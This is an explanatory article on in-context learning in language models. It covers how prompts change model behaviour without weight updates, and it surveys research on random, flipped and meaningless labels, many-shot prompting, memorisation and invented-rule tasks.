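# In-context learning: whether AI systems learn from examples and inferences as well as from training data

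## What is in-context learning, and how does it differ from training?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's performance or behaviour that comes from material in its prompt, without any change to the numbers stored inside the model. For example, if someone pastes in five sorted customer complaints followed by an unsorted one, the model will usually sort the last one the same way. The name dates from 2020, when OpenAI researchers used it in the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3. Training, the other way to get a model to do something new, changes the stored numbers.

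### How training changes a model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass.

The probabilities come out of a long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the stored numbers that the chain uses, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. They start out random, and so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model gets passages from a vast body of text in which the true next token is known. A formula called the loss scores each prediction: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token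 that really came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69. Then the training software works out the gradient, which tells for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and it moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of the step. For the largest GPT-3 model it was 0.00006, so a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 2 would become 0.79988. Laboratories use refinements of this rule that follow the same principle. One update changes the model very little, but OpenAI trained that model on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, or roughly a hundred thousand updates.

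Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a pretrained model, using a much smaller dataset. Before 2020 it was the usual way to get a model to do a particular task, and it typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. After fine-tuning, the model could do the task with no examples in its prompt, because the updates had stored what it needed in the weights. Learning stored in the weights, whether from pretraining or fine-tuning, is called in-weights learning.

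### What the model can read, and how it uses it

Most current language models build on the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head computes a score for every position it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in those proportions. The stored weights determine how the head computes the scores, but the scores also depend on the text. The same weights can therefore treat a word differently depending on what comes before it.

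A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next token, including the prompt and its own output so far. The context has a maximum length, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English. By the mid-2020s some systems could take in hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, although models often make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input than of material near either end. Text outside the limit has no effect on the prediction unless other software fetches it and puts it back in.

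Here is a prompt that teaches a rule nobody has used before:

```
heron   -> plim
spanner -> tosk
otter   -> plim
chisel  ->
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, worked examples that pair an input with its correct output. The fourth is the query. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "tosk". The two labels are invented, so the model cannot have learned in training that chisels are tosk. But its weights already held a great deal of information about herons, otters and spanners, including that two of them are animals and one is a tool. The demonstrations would be of little use without that knowledge.

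As the model reads these lines, its internal activity changes but its weights do not. The lists of numbers at each position now carry information about the pairs above them, and the attention heads can bring that information to the last line. In their survey of the field, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) write the process as Â ← F<sub>θ</sub>(D, Q), where D stands for the demonstrations, Q for the query, Â for the predicted answer and F<sub>θ</sub> for the model with its fixed weights θ.

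When the session ends, the software discards the internal activity, and nothing from the session remains in the model. A user who opens a new session and types "chisel ->" gets whatever the model would have produced without the demonstrations. Some products do carry information over by saving text and inserting it into later prompts, but the model has to process that text again each time. A company may also keep its users' conversations and train on them later, which is ordinary training.

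### How the GPT-3 paper named and measured the effect

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described an outer and an inner loop of learning. In the outer loop, pretraining gives the model a broad set of skills by changing its weights. In the inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", the model uses those skills to adapt to a task, or to recognise one, within a single sequence of text. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), the change during in-context learning occurs in the model's internal representations.

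A year before in-context learning got its name, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had also done tasks from text alone, but badly, scoring 4% on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that size was the obstacle, so they trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They tested these models under three conditions, none of which updated the weights. In the zero-shot condition, the model got an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations. In the one-shot condition it got one demonstration, and in the few-shot condition it got as many as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100.

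The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, in per cent, on four of the tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA, the examples cannot have supplied the answers, since they are other questions with other answers. The facts are stored in the weights, and the examples at most help the model produce them in the right form. The small gain from examples is also a little uncertain, because the few-shot figure comes from an official test server and the other two from a development set. On LAMBADA, many endings of a passage are plausible, and only the examples make it clear that exactly one word should follow.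 A single example lowered accuracy, possibly because the models needed several to recognise the pattern, as Brown and colleagues suggested.

For the symbol task, the researchers took 10,000 common words, put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, so that "succession" became something like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked the model for the original word. The model mostly failed when given only an instruction, but it got two thirds of the words right when given a hundred demonstrations. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns such tasks when it reads the examples, since it could hardly do them beforehand. They also thought such an artificial exercise was unlikely to appear in the training text, though they could not rule that out. Examples did not help the model reverse the letters of a word, no matter how many it was given.

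"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, did not claim that all few-shot performance comes from learning from the examples in the prompt. It noted that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn a language. The paper described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a new skill from scratch, and left open where GPT-3 fell on it for any given task. The two ends are now called task recognition and task learning.

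Accuracy rose sharply with model size. With a hundred demonstrations of the symbol task, the smallest model got 0.11% of the words right, the model with 1.3 billion weights got 4.2%, the one with 13 billion got 27.3%, and the full GPT-3 got 67.2%. Over the whole set of benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose faster with size than zero-shot accuracy did, so the bigger models were getting more out of the same examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the original threshold for in-context learning at around 100 billion weights and adds that better methods have kept lowering it. "Threshold" is perhaps too strong a word even for 2020, because the 13-billion-weight model solved more than a quarter of the symbol problems. Where the ability begins depends on the task and the accuracy required.

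GPT-3 is long out of date. The three conditions have outlived it, and researchers still use them.

### Other forms of in-context learning

Most research has studied prompts like the heron example, which list inputs with their labels, but many other things in a context also change what a model does. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) lists instructions, explanations added after the answers, and role prompts, such as a line attributing the text that follows to a masterful French translator. Language models can also continue a series of measurements that combines a steady trend with a seasonal swing, even though the series has no clear division into inputs and outputs.

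Lampinen and colleagues therefore propose a much wider definition. It covers any task in which a system makes a series of predictions and the best possible predictor does better with the whole sequence so far than with only the current item and its position. Training on such sequences will produce some kind of in-context learning. Their minimal case is a memory task, in which the system gets a piece of information at the first step and has to reproduce it after a delay. A model trained on this task can store and reproduce patterns that it never met in training, so it picks up something small from the context, even if that hardly seems to count as learning. Working out what a pronoun refers to is further along the spectrum. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Few-shot prompting is further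 along still.

*Nested Learning* (2025) argues that in-context learning as a general ability got less study than it might have because researchers narrowed its definition. The original definition applied to a language model of any design, but later work restricted it to transformers trained on next-token prediction.

The wide definition fits ordinary use better, since people mostly give models instructions and documents, and only occasionally rows of labelled examples. But under it, almost everything a language model does with a text counts as in-context learning. Experiments on few-shot prompts like the heron one are mainly evidence about few-shot prompts, and their findings may not hold for a role prompt.

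### Observation, inference and data

Demonstrations are data, so the contrast people sometimes draw between learning from examples and learning from data is not literally correct. The three lines about herons, spanners and otters could go unchanged into a prompt or a fine-tuning dataset. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the prompt gives F<sub>θ</sub>(D, Q), in which the examples D are an input to the model alongside the query Q. Fine-tuning on the same examples gives F<sub>θ′</sub>(Q), in which the examples are no longer part of the input and affect the output only through the change in weights from θ to θ′.

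Training and in-context learning differ in when the examples arrive, what they change and how long their effects last. The developer chooses the training data before anyone uses the model, while demonstrations arrive during use and the user can change them at any time. Training changes the model's weights, whereas demonstrations change its internal activity. A change to the weights therefore affects every user of that copy of the model until further training alters it, while a demonstration affects one session, and only for as long as it remains in the context.

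A model can use the examples in its prompt without drawing a conclusion that goes beyond them. An observation is a single piece of information the model takes in, such as that "heron" goes with "plim". Data are recorded observations, however they reach the model. An inference is a conclusion that is not among the observations. If the query in the prompt above were "heron" again, the model could answer by copying, without making an inference. The query "chisel" requires an inference because no example mentions chisels.

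The three examples also fit more than one rule. The rule might be that animals are plim and tools are tosk. But "heron" and "otter" both have five letters and "spanner" has seven, so it might equally be that five-letter words are plim and longer ones are tosk. Both rules give "tosk" for "chisel", so a correct answer there does not show which one the model's behaviour follows. "Badger" would show this, because it is an animal with six letters. The examples do not determine the answer for "badger", so a model that answers "plim" is relying on a preference from elsewhere, presumably from pretraining on text in which categories of things matter far more than the lengths of their names. On familiar tasks, pretraining can contribute so much that, as Lampinen and colleagues note, models sometimes answer accurately even after demonstrations with random labels.

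Learning from training data involves inference, just as learning from a prompt does. A model that had only memorised its training text could not handle new sentences, so in-weights learning must also extract regularities that no single passage states. A model's conclusions can also become input for further inference. If a model writes "animals are plim" before it answers, that sentence becomes part of its context, and the model processes it in later forward passes just as it processes the user's lines, whether or not it is true.

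### Three definitions of learning

Does any of this deserve the name "learning"? People who disagree about that often have different definitions in mind.

The best-known definition of learning in computer science comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience, with respect to some class of tasks and some measure of performance, if its performance on those tasks improves with the experience. If accuracy is the measure and demonstrations are the experience, GPT-3 learned the symbol task, because its accuracy rose from 8% to 45% to 67%. It did not learn the reversed-words task. The definition covers improvement from any cause, so a model that needed only a hint about the format of the answer meets it, as does one that worked out a new rule.

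Another definition of learning is based on how well a learner does on cases it has not seen. In the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives a random sample of labelled cases and must produce a rule. Let ε be the acceptable error rate on new cases from the same source, and δ the acceptable risk of an unlucky sample. The learner succeeds if, for any choice of ε and δ, a large enough sample gives it an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are finitely many candidate rules, N, and one of them is exactly right, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε cases are enough. For a thousand candidate rules, a 10% error rate and a 5% risk, that comes to 100 cases.

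Three demonstrations are far fewer than a hundred, but a model can still do well from three if it starts with a strong and suitable preference among the rules. This is why a PAC account of in-context learning has to include pretraining. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) therefore counts two samples, one for pretraining and one for the prompt. It defines a collection of tasks as efficiently learnable in context if neither sample has to grow faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) also argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense. He cautions, however, that the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies instead on its prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt, so experiments are needed to determine how far the ability goes.

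Psychologists have often defined learning as a lasting change in the learner that results from experience. Whether in-context learning fits this definition depends partly on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the set of stored weights, it learns nothing from a prompt, because the weights are identical before and after. This is true even though *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer block computes as if the context had temporarily altered some of its weights. If the learner is the model together with its context, it does change, and the change lasts as long as the session. The definition doesn't specify how long a change must last. Most people would not say that someone who remembers a telephone number only until she has dialled it has learned the number, but a session with a present-day model can run for hours and take in more text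 than several novels.

A system that saves notes is harder to classify as in-context learning or training. Suppose a program stores the sentence "animals are plim, tools are tosk" in a file and puts it at the top of every later prompt. Experience has permanently changed the program's behaviour, but the change is stored in the file, and the model's weights are the same as before.

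## Do models use the examples they are shown?

A model that sorts film reviews correctly after reading a few sorted examples may have learned the rule from them (task learning), or the examples may only have shown it that the task is to judge sentiment, which it could already do (task recognition). Both lead to the same answers when the examples are correct, so researchers usually distinguish them by giving the examples wrong or meaningless labels and checking whether the model's answers change.

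Suppose the query is a glowing review, and the prompt contains other glowing reviews labelled in one of four ways:

| Type of labels | Label on the other glowing reviews | Answer from task recognition | Answer from task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive | positive |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | positive | no rule to learn |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative |
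| Meaningless | foo | a guess | foo |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the random-label test on six language models, ranging from one with 774 million weights to GPT-3. They tested the four smaller models on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, and the two largest on only six of these. Each prompt held 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most cases the models still did clearly better with randomly labelled examples than with none.

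Because the pairing of texts and labels seemed to matter so little, Min and colleagues changed the other parts of the examples one at a time to find what explained the gain. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce a label, but by at most 2 points when it scored how probable the text was under each label. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, worked about as well as no examples, or worse. So the examples seemed to convey the possible answers, the kind of text and the layout, but very little about which text goes with which answer. This fit the theory that a model uses examples as evidence about which task, among those it already knows, it is being asked to do, which is a form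 of Bayesian inference.

For Min and colleagues, whether models learn from examples depends on the definition of learning. If learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, their results suggest that models learn no new tasks from a prompt. If it also includes adapting to the inputs, the labels and the format, the models did learn.

The averages hid a good deal of variation, however. In the worst case that Min and colleagues reported, random labels cost one model nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets separately, mainly with two open models of 6 and 20 billion weights. They varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the results:

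accuracy = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × share of correct labels

The slope β<sub>1</sub>, called sensitivity in the paper, averaged 0.309 in its set-up. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels thus lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points, and going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered it by about 31. On individual datasets the slope ran from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a hate-speech dataset. Datasets with a slope under 0.1 were mostly those where the models barely beat guessing, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

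They also measured how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels. To do this, they divided the accuracy gap between correct and random labels by the gap between correct labels and no examples. If accuracy is 50% without examples, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones, the ratio is (80 − 70)/(80 − 50), or one third. The ratio varied as widely between datasets as the slope did.

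The 31-point figure isn't directly comparable with Min and colleagues' 2.6. When a task has two labels, making every label wrong produces a consistent rule that reverses the right one, whereas random labels follow no rule. Some of the sensitivity that Yoo and colleagues found therefore comes from models starting to adopt the reversed rule, which is evidence that they use the labels.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after correct examples and 0.57 after random ones answers correctly both times, even though the random labels made it much less certain. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore recorded the probabilities for models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that would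 fit. When a model could do the task at all, random labels nearly always lowered the probability of the right answer. For the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, they did so on all nine tasks. On film reviews, the average logarithm of that probability fell by 0.51, equivalent to a drop of about 40% in the probability.

Kossen and colleagues gave four possible reasons why Min and colleagues' 2022 study found so little damage from random labels: it did not measure probabilities, it used only 16 examples when the damage grows with more, all but one of its models had under 20 billion weights, and on some tasks its models may have been close to guessing. Kossen and colleagues' models also learned a task that cannot have been in the training data, an ability that random-label tests on public datasets can't establish. Min and colleagues' measurements still hold for the models and prompts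 they used, but the broader claim people often took from them, that models ignore the labels, does not hold.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels contain no rule, so they can't show whether a model would follow a rule that contradicts its training. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by reversing the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were marked negative and vice versa. They used 16 examples per label and scored the model's answers against the original labels. A model that follows the reversed examples perfectly should therefore score close to zero, while a score around 50% means the examples and the trained meaning of the labels have roughly cancelled out.

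OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 90.3% when the examples had correct labels and 22.5% when the labels were reversed, so it followed the reversed rule on more than three quarters of the questions. Models in Google's PaLM family fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing, and small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override trained meanings appears in larger models. Size was not the only factor, because Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, never scored below the level of guessing, even at 540 billion weights.

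For the other test, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning from training. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than chance, while the one with 540 billion did well above chance. Instruction tuning helped on this test, with the smallest Flan-PaLM beating the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on average. The tuning had made the models better at picking up new labels but less likely to go against the meaning of familiar ones.

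In the same year, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured task recognition and task learning side by side. In their definition, a model relies on recognition alone if

p(y | x, {(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)}) = p(y | x, {x<sub>i</sub>}, {y<sub>i</sub>})

Here x is the query, y is its predicted label, and x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the example texts and labels. The equation means that the prediction depends on which texts and labels appear in the prompt, not on how they are paired. With random labels, a model can use the examples only in this way. To isolate learning, the researchers removed the instructions and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. They found that even "0" tends to be associated with "negative" in models' training, so they reassigned the numbers for every query.

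The experiments compared random labels with numbers as labels on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. With random labels, a GPT-3 model of 350 million weights beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples added much. With numbers as labels, scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples, though small models gained nothing from extra examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with ordinary, correct labels. The rise was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

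Pan and colleagues grant that a model might learn the number labels by linking them to concepts from pretraining, for instance by treating "1" as a new name for "positive", and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The test therefore shows that the pairing in the prompt controls the answer, but not that the model has formed a new concept. Later studies suggest that task recognition and task learning are distinct abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found separate attention heads for them, and Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they compete during pretraining.

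The largest GPT-3 learned number labels in one study, but in the other its accuracy with flipped labels fell only to the level of guessing. Meaningless labels are evidently easier for a model to adopt than labels that mean the opposite. Kossen and colleagues saw the same difference in their experiments, where models learned correct labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and flipped ones slowest of all. The models predicted flipped labels better than chance but remained much less certain than with correct labels, and this gap had stopped narrowing by the time the context was full. Telling the model in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped only at first.

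On this basis, Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that large models can override what they learned in training. They disagree with Wei and colleagues partly because Wei and colleagues counted a model as overriding its training if it usually gave the flipped answer, while Kossen and colleagues required it to become as certain of flipped labels as of correct ones. The models Kossen and colleagues tested were also smaller than the largest PaLM. They also dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions when shown flipped labels, because theirs did.

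Results for newer small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights with up to eight examples. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, eight correct examples raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, and eight with flipped labels lowered it to 52.8%. The paper concludes that a few examples cannot overturn what label words mean to models of this size. That seems too strong, because eight flipped examples led the model to give the flipped label for 52.6% of film reviews, and the influence of the examples was still growing as their number rose from one to eight. Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for tasks with two labels.

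*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. They included Mamba2 and Zamba2 models that have only 1.2 to 1.3 billion weights and aren't standard transformers. So the 2023 finding that only very large models can follow flipped labels no longer holds as a general rule. However, these two studies used small models, so they provide little evidence about how the largest current systems respond to flipped labels.

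*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the examples are correct but contradict what the model expects. When a model that takes in both images and text is shown a picture of a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, it often answers "2". The researchers added pictures of other animals to the prompt, each with its number of visible legs, and made similar prompts for colours, shapes, directions and positions. With 16 examples, the accuracy of a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights rose by 27.2 points on pictures that violated expectations and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had merely conveyed the format of the answer, accuracy should have risen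 about equally on both kinds of picture.

These models could already count legs, at least roughly, and the examples got them to count instead of giving the animal's usual number. In terms of the earlier dispute, this looks more like task recognition strong enough to override a trained expectation than like learning a new rule. Versions with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less from the examples, and shuffling the labels made little difference for them, much as in the 2022 experiments.

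### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Most early tests used a few dozen examples at most, because no more would fit into the context. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, used up to about two thousand, on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. In one dataset, the task is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, so ten examples leave most categories with none. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and a context of 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average and by up to 50.8. The software allowed only valid labels as answers, so the improvement did not come from fewer invalid answers.

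A model given a thousand examples might combine them all into one general rule, or it might find the few that resemble the query and answer as they do. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on two experiments. In the first, they chose the examples most similar to each bank query, which raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 when it held 1,500, presumably because a random set of that size nearly always includes something similar. In the second, they restricted the model's attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples, while the query could still draw on all of them. Accuracy was nearly as good as before. It should have fallen further if the model had to build its rule by comparing distant examples.

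A model that looks up a similar example still uses the pairing between text and label, so it does more than recognise the task. But this method fails when the answer depends on the examples as a whole. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) divided tasks along these lines and tested 12 long-context models. The best models did well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens when finding similar examples was enough, but the performance of many models had already dropped sharply at 16,000 tokens on tasks that require all the examples. Adding examples improved classification and summarising, but translation and reasoning showed no clear trend.

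More capable models may also need fewer examples. When Bertsch and colleagues gave up to 3,000 examples to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, accuracy levelled off early, and at least some of the improvement came from the models producing fewer invalid labels. For reasoning problems, the examples usually contain worked steps as well as answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that such examples mostly helped models that were recent and strong at the time to match the expected output format. In most settings, these models did best with no examples. Min and colleagues had found something similar for labels, but the likely reason here is different: a model that can already work through the problem has little to learn from the examples except how to present the answer.

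### Examples that bring back memorised text

Examples can also improve results by making it easier for a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on public datasets they had selected as being part of its training data. They split an item from a dataset in two, gave the model the first part and the item's label, and checked whether it produced the second part exactly or almost exactly. The examples in the prompt were other items from the same dataset, split in the same way.

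Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. Most of the increase came from the texts of the demonstrations, and little from the labels. Where demonstrations improved GPT-4's accuracy on the actual tasks, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of text it could reproduce, and it was more accurate on the items it could reproduce than on the others.

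This correlation doesn't show that the memorised text caused the right answers. The 75% figure probably also overstates how much was memorised. It comes from a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence contains a pronoun and the second repeats part of the first, replacing the pronoun with a name. After being shown two hundred pairs, a model could construct many of the second sentences without having seen them before.

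Even so, the finding matters for the label experiments, which mostly use old public datasets. Golchin and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both tested models on TREC (a set of questions) and RTE (a set of sentence pairs). If a model has memorized the right answers, it can score well whatever the labels in the prompt are, and the experimenter will underestimate how much it would rely on labels on data it hasn't memorized.

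### Conflicting examples and their order

Kossen and colleagues tested how models respond to examples that contradict one another. In some prompts, the first half of the examples had correct labels and the second half had flipped ones. Other prompts reversed that order or alternated between the two. All three kinds contained equally many correct and flipped labels, so a learner that gave every example the same weight would answer them all alike. The models leaned towards whichever rule came last. This is useful when someone corrects earlier examples later in the same prompt, but it also gives whoever adds the last examples disproportionate influence.

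A single wrong example can make a model much less accurate. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights tasks that they could do only at chance level without examples. In one task, the model had to work out from solved sums which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for. The correct examples might fit addition, for instance, while the wrong one fit multiplication. Across all the tests, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of the eight examples were right.

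On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer used the wrong example's operation in 81% of cases for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and 71% for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. This seems at odds with Min and colleagues' finding that a prompt full of random labels does little harm, but their models could rely on tasks they knew from pretraining. A model can learn what an invented symbol means only from the examples.

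The harm from the wrong example also depended on its position in the prompt. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which rearranging the same examples raised or lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Bertsch and colleagues found that order matters less in long prompts. Reshuffling a thousand examples changed less than half as many answers as reshuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on the dataset with 151 labels. Models apparently do better when examples with different labels are close together.

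The effect of position may be weaker in larger models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 32 billion weights have a pronounced tendency to treat material differently depending on where it appears in the prompt, and that the tendency is also pronounced in languages other than English. Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, were almost immune. If the same is true of demonstrations, the position effects that Jiao and colleagues measured may be largely a weakness of small models. A wrong example could still do harm in a large model, because a model can treat every position alike and still give one bad example too much weight.

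## Can a model learn something new from its context?

A good test of whether a model can learn something new from its context uses material that is very unlikely to have appeared in its pretraining data. Researchers have tried strings of random tokens, rules about invented symbols, a language with almost no presence on the web, and documents that experts wrote for these tests. Film reviews and bank customers' questions are poor test material because the model may have already learned the task, and sometimes even the test answers, during pretraining.

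### Patterns of random tokens

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, drew tokens at random and then repeated part of the sequence, as in this prompt:

```
Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids
```

The correct next token is "node", which followed "Category 40 ids" the first time. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts per task on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and on newer Llama models with up to 8 billion. When the repeated pattern was ten tokens long, accuracy was 4.8% for the Pythia model with 70 million weights, 51.8% for the one with 160 million, and 99.3% for the one with 410 million. All the larger ones scored above 98%.

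A random sequence has almost certainly never appeared in the training text, so the models can't have remembered the answer. Memorisation therefore doesn't fully explain in-context learning, though Golchin and colleagues found that examples help GPT-4 reproduce memorised text. Niu and colleagues accept that models also memorise, and that this has probably inflated many results on public datasets.

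Repeating a sequence is a modest achievement, though, and it doesn't show what kind of procedure the models use. A text editor's copy command is a symbolic algorithm, which means it works the same way on any characters, however rare. If a model had learned something similar, it should copy rare tokens as accurately as common ones. Niu and colleagues could not count how often each token occurred in training, so they used its number in the model's vocabulary as a rough guide. Lower numbers tend to belong to more common tokens, because the software that builds these vocabularies adds common character sequences first. In every Pythia model, accuracy fell as the tokens got rarer. For the largest, the correlation between a token's number and accuracy was −0.76.

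Small changes to the task also did a lot of damage, even with common tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated pattern of ten tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted that differ each time | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Pick the last of four tokens | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Pick the second of four tokens | 22.4 | 40.0 |
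| Give the label that goes with one token in the input | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten irrelevant tokens in the input | 66.9 | 71.8 |

In the third and fourth tasks, the prompt contained several demonstrations, each a row of four tokens followed by the one in the chosen position. The rule "take the second token" is as simple as "take the last token", but the larger Pythia model did no better at it than random guessing among the four.

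Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm. The evidence against memorisation is strong. The evidence from rare tokens against a symbolic algorithm is less conclusive, because a model has had little practice with these tokens and may represent them poorly, and even a general copying procedure would make mistakes on poorly represented input. Poor representation doesn't explain the trouble with second position, where the tokens were ordinary English words. The researchers also checked earlier stages of training and found that the gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early and then stabilised, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed it.

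### Rules about invented symbols

In his experiments, de Wynter asked models to work out rules rather than continue sequences. Eight of his nine tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, whether "abcabb" occurs in a string of a's, b's and c's, whether the second half of a string is the reverse of the first, and whether a series of moves leads from the start of a maze to the exit. The ninth task is to calculate how much credit remains in a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases. To make the models rely on the examples, he used as little ordinary language as he could in the items and generated them with small random programs.

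He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with 0 to 100 examples and several styles of prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Guessing would score 50%, and because he deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the items, a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score around 95%. Averaged over the models, the best settings reached 94% on finding "abcabb", 80% on the even number of zeros, 63% on escaping the maze and 61% on the reversed strings.

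The models did learn from the examples. Accuracy usually peaked with 50 to 100 of them, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but rose with more examples, nearly reaching the level achieved with the original instructions, so the models must have been learning the task from the examples.

He nevertheless concludes that in-context learning, though it counts as learning by definition, generalises weakly. His definition requires a learner to handle new items from any source, including sources unlike that of the examples. He therefore built five test sets, the first from the same source as the examples and the others from sources progressively less like it, such as ones with mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell as the sources became less similar, most of all when the prompt asked for a chain of thought,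 the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. In his view, the models pick up statistical regularities in the examples and miss the relation that defines the task.

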